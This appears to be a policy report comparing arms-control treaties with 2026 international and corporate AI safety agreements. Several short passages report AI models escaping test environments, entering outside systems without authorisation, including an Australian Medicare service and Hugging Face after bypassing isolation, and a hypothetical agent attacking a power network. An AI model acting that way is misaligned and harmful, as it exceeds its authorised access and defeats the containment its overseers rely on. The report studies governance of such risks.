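The agreement required large cuts to what the navies had planned, but smaller cuts to what taxpayers would have funded. Congress was already resisting the cost of the American programme, and the Japanese navy was taking about a third of the national budget. Some of the cancelled ships would probably never have been completed even without the agreement.

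The treaty provided for no inspectors. Governments told one another when they laid a keel and how much the ship would weigh, and relied on naval attachés and spies for the rest. A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, but its weight is easy to misstate, and the known cheating was mostly about weight. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a country could build. Italy and Japan both built cruisers that were at least a tenth over the limit. The British found out about one of them, the *Gorizia*, when an explosion forced her into dock at Gibraltar in 1936, months before the treaty expired.

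The *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, was nearly twice the size the Washington Naval Treaty permitted, but she did not breach it. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, and Japan laid her keel in November 1937. Her designers started work while Japan was still a member, but the treaty did not forbid design work.

Japan therefore left the central limit lawfully instead of breaking it. That limit, on battleships, had held for about fourteen years, but it had also led the navies to race to build cruisers instead. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan had to negotiate a second treaty to limit those. An AI agreement that capped only the size of training runs could similarly push developers to compete on whatever it left uncapped.

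### SALT and the radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972, one of which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The United States kept its 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union kept about 1,600, including those it was still building. Both sides complied with the freeze, but their arsenals still grew. The American government had no plans for more launchers and was instead fitting each missile with several warheads, which the agreement did not limit. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

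SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, would have capped each side at 2,250 missile launchers and bombers. The Soviet Union would have had to retire about 250 and the United States about 30, which it could have taken from bombers in storage. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off ratification, and the treaty never came into force. Both governments still kept to its main limits for several years, though for most of that time neither had to give up much to do so. In November 1986, after accusing the Soviet Union of several breaches, the United States deliberately exceeded one of the limits by putting another bomber armed with cruise missiles into service.

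The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, required more. It confined each side's defences against long-range missiles to two sites, later one, although the United States had planned about a dozen. It also allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia.

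The treaty set no penalty for building the radar, but the Soviet leadership wanted a new agreement on strategic weapons, and the Reagan administration said it would not conclude one until the radar came down. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar was a violation, and his government dismantled it. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power since construction began, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to American pressure. The United States lawfully ended the treaty in 2002 by withdrawing, because it wanted to build missile defences.

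### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further than SALT. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The United States had begun deploying its newest ones in Europe only in 1983, and was still deploying them when it agreed to scrap them.

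The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is one of the late Cold War treaties that Downs and colleagues concede may be exceptions to their theory. It set no penalties, but its inspections were the strictest either side had ever accepted. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and returned at short notice. Each side also kept a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The total ban made the inspectors' work easier, since finding a single banned missile would have proved a breach.

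The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. By the American account, Russia began testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In 2018 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said Russia had used this exception to disguise the programme. It tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, then at less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together, he said, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied the breach and accused the United States of violations.

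In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, about six years after it believed the tests had begun. It tried diplomacy, then trade restrictions on two Russian companies, and finally withdrew in August 2019. Its only strong penalty was to end the treaty, which also freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. China gave the United States another reason to leave. China had never been a party, and Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of its land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if it had joined. The ban put the United States at a greater disadvantage as China's forces grew.

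### New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The two governments had seven years to meet its limits, and their first exchange of data shows how much each had to change:

| | Limit from 2018 | United States, February 2011 | Russia, February 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
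| All launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

Russia was already below two of the three limits, so the treaty mainly ruled out a future Russian build-up. The United States had to make larger cuts, though mostly in ageing systems and empty launchers.

Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this arrangement broke down. The two countries stopped inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them. In January 2023 the State Department formally reported that Russia was not complying. The next month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, and in June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both governments said they would still respect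 the treaty's limits on weapons.

New START inspections broke down three years before the treaty expired, over the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with the number of warheads. Inspectors could no longer confirm compliance, but each side could still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and each could add warheads to its existing missiles if the other did. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. An AI agreement between rivals would be exposed to their other disputes in the same way.

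### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It required little change from the United States, because Richard Nixon had already renounced such weapons in 1969. It could have required a great deal of change from the Soviet Union, but the Soviet leadership ignored it. Around the time the convention took effect, the Soviet government was building up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian laboratories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The Soviet biological weapons programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people.

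The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the visits soon stopped, and it never opened its military sites. No state imposed serious sanctions for the breach.

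Secrecy also fed Soviet suspicions. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he toured their old facilities in 1991. Because the treaty had no inspections, it provided no way to catch Soviet cheating or to correct the mistaken belief that the Americans were also cheating.

Governments later tried to add inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposed system because it might have exposed companies' proprietary information. AI developers could raise the same objection to inspectors who asked to see their models or training methods.

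### Unequal duties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, and they promise only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The most capable parties therefore accepted the vaguest duty, and it did not restrain them. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty came into force in 1970 and more than 60,000 by 1986.

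Most of the other members had no prospect of building a bomb, and for them, as Raustiala points out, compliance required no change in behavior. The smaller group that could have built one is a better test. Sweden had done years of preparatory research, and West Germany and Japan had the industry for it. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty is probably part of the reason, but much of the restraint had other causes. West Germany and Japan lived under American protection. Taiwan began secret weapons work in the 1960s and South Korea in the 1970s, and both eventually gave it up under American pressure. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built weapons.

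The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which maintains a database of arms-control agreements, reports that they carry out about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities. They have a mixed record of detecting violations. Iraq ran a large secret programme while inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared, and the world learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In North Korea, inspectors took samples in 1992 that showed the government was lying about its plutonium. Years of threats and offers followed, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments knew about the violation but could not or would not impose penalties severe enough to stop it.

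Wasil and colleagues recount how an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Because the agency cannot punish anyone itself, it reported Iran to the Security Council. Sanctions and long negotiations led to a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits and closer inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran then began to exceed the limits, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. A penalty deters a breach only if compliance brings relief from it, and Iran's compliance did not prevent the return of US sanctions.

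Wasil and colleagues see two features of the nuclear system as possible models for AI. States that give up the bomb share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology, and countries with advanced nuclear industries are guaranteed 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board. Both features encourage states to join. But a treaty that copied the whole nuclear bargain would let the leading AI powers keep developing AI while all other states promised not to, so it would place almost no limits on the frontier developers.

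### When powerful states held back

The clearest cases of restraint are capital ships after 1922 and intermediate-range missiles after 1987. In both, governments gave up weapons they were already building or deploying, and in return each got the same restraint from a rival it feared. The forbidden weapons were large and slow to produce in numbers. A government that saw its rival start to build could respond before it fell far behind, so the gain from cheating was small and the threat of a renewed race was credible. As long as this was true, neither treaty needed a list of penalties.

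The Soviet biological programme had none of these features. The United States had given up its own weapons before it got anything in return, laboratories are easy to disguise, and states can't respond to a breach they don't know about. AI lies somewhere between the two. A very large data centre is about as hard to hide as a shipyard, but a better training method is easier to hide because it can fit in a few files.

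Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and the biological weapons case supports them. Verification is not always enough, as North Korea showed, and it does not always require inspectors, since satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar and a defector exposed Biopreparat. Inspections also depend on the mutual interest that makes restraint possible. An article in War on the Rocks about AI agreements argues that verification cannot create that interest where it does not exist. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that the interest arose in the nuclear case because governments thought nuclear war so dangerous that they accepted inspections they might otherwise have rejected as too costly or intrusive. Most governments have not yet shown that they fear frontier AI as much.

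Powerful states have usually left treaties whose limits they no longer wanted, as Japan did in 1934 and the United States did in 2002 and 2019. A state that can leave lawfully has less need to cheat, so the number of breaches understates how often treaties failed to restrain states.

A handful of treaties can't show which of these conditions matters most. The conditions tend to occur together, because rivals who badly want a limit are also more willing to admit inspectors. In 1987, for example, the effect of Gorbachev's leadership can't be separated from the effect of inspections. Several of the cases also come from a single rivalry, between Washington and Moscow, and talks that failed because the proposed limit was too deep left no treaty to study. Undetected cheating is recorded as compliance. If Pasechnik had not defected in 1989, historians might still list the Biological Weapons Convention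 among the treaties that the great powers kept.

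## Whom do AI agreements between governments constrain?

No government has yet given up anything on AI comparable to the battleships scrapped under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 or the missiles eliminated under the INF Treaty of 1987. Governments have written one treaty on AI and several summit declarations, the UN has set up a scientific panel, and the United States and China have reached some understandings that they describe in different words. None of these forces a frontier developer to change its plans, though the reasons differ.

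### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed early in 2025. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, must ratify the convention before it takes effect, and none did so in its first year.

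Members of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide for transparency, remedies and risk assessment. They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but each member decides that for itself.

Under Article 3, the duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a member can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. It announces its choice in a declaration, which it may amend at any time. During the negotiations, the United States wanted companies left out unless a government opted in, while the EU wanted them covered. Letting each member choose was the compromise. The EU intends to meet its obligations through its AI Act, which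 it passed before signing the agreement.

The same article excludes national defence entirely and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, provided the activities respect international law. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A developer could therefore train a model of any size without coming under the convention. The duties would begin when people started to use the model, and only if the developer's government had chosen to apply them to companies.

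Within two years of joining, members must report on what they have done, and they settle disputes by negotiation. The convention sets no penalty. China took no part in drafting it and could join only by invitation, with the consent of every existing member. The Trump administration, which opposes international rules on AI, seems unlikely to ratify what its predecessor signed. The convention may still make it harder for European governments to drop protections they already have, an effect like the one Simmons and Hopkins found in monetary policy, but it would do very little to constrain frontier developers.

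### Summit declarations

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU declared that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed. The signatories promised joint research on the risks and said that developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The declaration set no limits, deadlines or reporting duties, so it would be hard to say what would breach it.

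At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for the following summit. China attended but didn't sign. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty governments, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that set no thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than eighty other governments, but it relied on voluntary initiatives.

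The selection effect that Downs and colleagues describe would produce this pattern. China, one of the two most capable states, stayed out of the Seoul statement, which set out more specific work on frontier models than any other summit text. Both states later signed on again, to a text that committed them to little. Four summits are too few to prove that selection explains the pattern, and China may have stayed out of the Seoul statement for reasons unrelated to its depth.

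### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel of forty experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The resolution covers only non-military AI. It requires the panel to write an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any, and it contains no requirements or requests for developers.

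In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel has no power over the American government, which suggests that the United States would also oppose a body that did. Chatham House also sees a difficulty in the UN's habit of deciding by consensus, which tends to weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

The panel might also matter if rivals race because they disagree about the danger. A scientific assessment that both believe could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where assurance that the other side will cooperate matters more than penalties. For that to happen, the governments that host the leading developers would have to trust the panel.

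### Autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision, have better membership. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel. After 13 years of discussion, the members agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

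These talks work by consensus, so the states best able to build such weapons can veto any rule that would stop them. They can also agree to a ban but define the weapon so narrowly that nobody is building it. In 2018 China proposed defining unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, act without human control for the entire task, can't be switched off, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. A weapon would need all five features to fall under a ban written that way, so a lethal drone with an off switch would escape it. The definition in the draft is therefore a better guide to the agreement's depth than its legal form is.

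### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, had talked about AI before. They held one round of official talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included that statement in their accounts of the meeting.

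The subject returned under Donald Trump in May 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. In July, Reuters reported plans for the new administration's first official AI dialogue with China. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and that it would keep tightening its controls anyway. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September during trade consultations, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive.

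Xi then made a state visit to Washington. As it ended on 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed both the next day.

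ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which nearly match. The American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said the two sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The next exchange is to take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. These differences are small, but they mean the governments had not agreed on a single wording even for a promise to talk.

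Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent gave some details in November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident, and he expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and by 17 November the governments had not named a date for the talks due that month.

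On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's risks.

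The evidence for the best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting is Bessent's account. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. It promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains nothing on AI. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but China has not publicly committed to what he described. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge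 of military AI* (2026) reported that more than a week later neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

### What the two promises would require

In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, Bessent first applies the military promise to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations. Warships already carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a person, because the crew has only seconds to react. The broad version of the promise would be deep, since it would stop either navy from handing such jobs to AI. The narrow version would require much less, since neither government is known to have planned to let software launch a major operation by itself.

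"Involved" is equally vague. It could mean that an officer approves each target, or that an officer approved the whole operation the day before and the software chose the targets. Outsiders would struggle to tell these apart, because a drone looks the same whether or not someone is watching its feed, and a software update can remove the person overnight. The gain from cheating would be largest in a war, when speed matters most and the threat of ending cooperation afterwards matters least. But neither government wants a machine to start a war by accident, so each has reason to keep a human in charge to prevent that, whatever the other does and even without a penalty for breaking the promise.

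A government's incentive to use the incident channel also depends on the case. Suppose an American AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese power company's network. Washington would want to warn Beijing quickly so that nobody mistook the accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries about that mistake and thinks the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond. But if a model showed an alarming new skill inside a laboratory, with no effects outside it, a warning would reveal to a rival what the laboratory could do. The laboratory's government would have good reason to stay silent, and the rival would probably never find out.

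In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because the definition is missing, the September texts leave it unclear whether Washington would have to report any such incident to Beijing or only one involving a Chinese website.

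A government can pass on only what it knows. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York's law gives them about 72 hours to do so, but in both states the reports go to state officials. The federal government has relied on a voluntary framework under which developers give it up to 30 days with a new model before release. A federal promise to warn Beijing would therefore depend on companies and state officials who had not made that promise.

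### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Is a capable party a member? | Must it depart from its plans? | Would others see a breach? | Would a breach cost more than it gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | US signed only; China outside | Hardly; training and defence are exempt | Partly, through members' reports | Unlikely; no penalty |
| Summit declarations | Both US and China in 2023 and 2026 | No | Little to breach | Does not arise |
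| UN panel and dialogue | Open to all; US opposed the panel's appointment | No | Nothing to breach | Does not arise |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Yes | Not yet | No rules yet | Undecided |
| US–China incident channel | Yes, both | Slightly, if it must share bad news | Only if the incident became known | Sometimes, if silence risked a clash |
| US–China promise on military AI | Yes, by the American account | Probably little | Rarely | Unclear; no announced penalty |

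The entries on membership come from signatures, votes and official statements, except the last, which depends on Bessent. Most of the entries on plans are judgements, because they compare a text with the private intentions of governments and developers. If either military had been preparing to let AI launch large operations, "probably little" would be wrong and the promise would be the deepest in the table. The entries on detection for the two American–Chinese promises are guesses about what spies, defectors and leaks would reveal. None of the texts sets a penalty, but a government could still punish a breach informally, for instance by ending the talks, though how much that would hurt depends on how much the other side values them.

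### Empty talk or a first step?

A sceptic would say that the rivals have given up nothing. At first, both governments treated calls for restraint as a trick. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing frontier development with Chinese cooperation. Chinese state-backed media accused him of fearmongering to help America, while Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The rhetoric has since cooled, but both governments still make policy as if they were in a race. Bessent said on CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The new chip rule, which Washington imposed without China's consent, did more than any other measure that week to constrain a capable party.

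The history of contacts between the Chinese and American militaries also supports the sceptic. The two countries set up a defence telephone link in 2008, but that has not guaranteed that both sides will use it. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers and China declined. Chatham House expects serious AI governance to come only after a crisis has made inaction clearly worse than cooperation.

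*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues more hopefully that states nearly always start this way. Cooperation on aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, it says, began with narrow, practical measures and grew from there. It finds that governments worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. Their rules are also converging. South Korea and China both use roughly 10^26 FLOP of training compute as a reference point for the most advanced systems, and a bill in the US Congress proposes something similar. The article suggests building on this with a common definition of a critical incident, such as stolen model weights or loss of control, and a reporting window of about 72 hours.

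Shared definitions would be useful because nobody can verify a limit on frontier models until the parties agree what a frontier model is. The managerial school would add that clear rules prevent many breaches by themselves. But most of the convergence that GCSP describes is in domestic law or voluntary frameworks, and a government makes no promise to its rival by regulating its own companies. Aviation and disease surveillance are mostly coordination problems, so successful cooperation there is weak evidence that it would work in an AI race, where a government may gain by cheating.

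The history of the Cold War partly supports both views. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, signed a ban on nuclear tests above ground within two months, and reached the first SALT agreements nine years later, as the hopeful reading predicts. But the hotline itself followed the Cuban missile crisis, as Chatham House would expect, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986. The hotline may have helped bring about the later treaties, or the same fear of war may have produced all of these agreements.

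The agreements of 2026 could be shallow today and still lead to deeper ones, so the two readings disagree mainly about what comes next. Announcements do little to settle this, because rivals would announce a dialogue whether or not they meant to cooperate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments would set up an incident channel 90% of the time if they were moving towards real limits and 80% of the time if they weren't. Seeing them set one up should then raise an observer's estimate that they are serious from 50% to only 53%. An act that hurts the government taking it would be much stronger evidence. If serious governments would report an embarrassing and still secret accident 30% of the time, and others only 3%, one such report would raise the estimate from 50% to 91%.

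The strongest evidence for the hopeful reading would be a warning that put its sender at a disadvantage, especially if the other side could not have learned of the incident by itself. It would also be strong evidence if one government delayed a release or abandoned a weapon because the other did the same. The hopeful reading would gain further support if the channel stayed open during a dispute over Taiwan or chips, since New START's inspections did not survive the war in Ukraine. Several years of meetings with no definition of an incident would favour the sceptic, as would a serious accident that one government hid from the other.

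Starting with easy subjects makes the early record harder to interpret. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says the United States and China may prefer to start with farm trade, where they can show results and build trust, before they turn to AI and chips. Success with soybeans would be little evidence of whether either government would accept a limit on its best AI models, though starting there may be good diplomacy. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A published text defining a reportable incident would be a modest advance, and would for the first time give each government something specific that it could catch the other breaking.

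## Do the leading firms' own commitments constrain them?

The companies that train the best American models have signed several joint safety promises, so the most capable parties are already members. It is less clear that keeping these promises requires them to do much that they wouldn't do anyway. If a firm gives up revenue, delays a release or loses part of its lead to keep a promise, that is some evidence that the promise constrains it. But outsiders need to be able to confirm that the firm made the sacrifice and had no other good reason to.

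### The Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven American developers promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, protect the weights and share information about risks. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, went further. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed. So did China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement at the same summit. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign the commitments.

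Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so. That could be a very deep commitment, since keeping it might mean cancelling the company's best model. But each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and can change them later, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

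The wording also leaves room for dispute. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety details about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, while Google said it had kept its commitments. They disagreed partly over whether an "experimental" release counts as a release. Chayes and Chayes blame this kind of ambiguity for most apparent breaches. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for xAI's record. The company had only a draft framework ready for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for the final version, and launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report.

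### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which own far more AI computing power than most developers use, did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

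The fullest account of the text is webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and they must keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
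2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The auditors ask whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that worked as designed would pass. The accord names no capability at which a company must stop training, and it leaves each company to find its own auditor. The requirement that models do not break into other people's systems is the only demanding one, because it specifies a result instead of a procedure. Three signatories had recently failed to meet it. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation, and Mascellino notes that Meta and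 OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their assigned environments.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

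| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Must a company ever stop? | No | Yes, above thresholds it sets itself | No |
| Outside scrutiny | Testing by outside experts | Outside evaluation where appropriate | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

Much of what the accord requires was already happening. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. All six had published safety policies: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023, Google in 2024, and Meta, xAI and Nvidia in 2025. OpenAI's board had had a safety committee since 2024, and OpenAI and Google had both let outside groups test some of their models. According to PPC Land, the federal government's own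 voluntary pre-release review of models began with an executive order of 2 June 2026.

Anthropic already had the outside scrutiny that the third layer requires. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had assessed Anthropic's claims about the danger of sabotage by its models. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a later report with access to the unredacted text. The accord probably required the most from Meta and xAI, which had a thinner public record of outside evaluation, and the least from Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips to the others.

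### Scoring the promises

The best study of whether companies keep such promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. It turned the eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to all sixteen companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

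The scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets zero. The 17% probably understates what developers do to protect their weights, because they have strong commercial reasons to protect them and good security reasons not to explain how. A score can also overstate a company's security. OpenAI had the highest score in 2025, and in the summer of 2026 one of its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Deutscher reports that the model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

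In a second study, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks that companies published after Seoul. They found twelve, although twenty companies had promised one, and scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, so known methods could have closed a good part of the shortfall. Nearly all the frameworks failed to specify what capabilities would make the company pause development. Specifying them is close to the core of the Seoul promise, which is hard to break without them.

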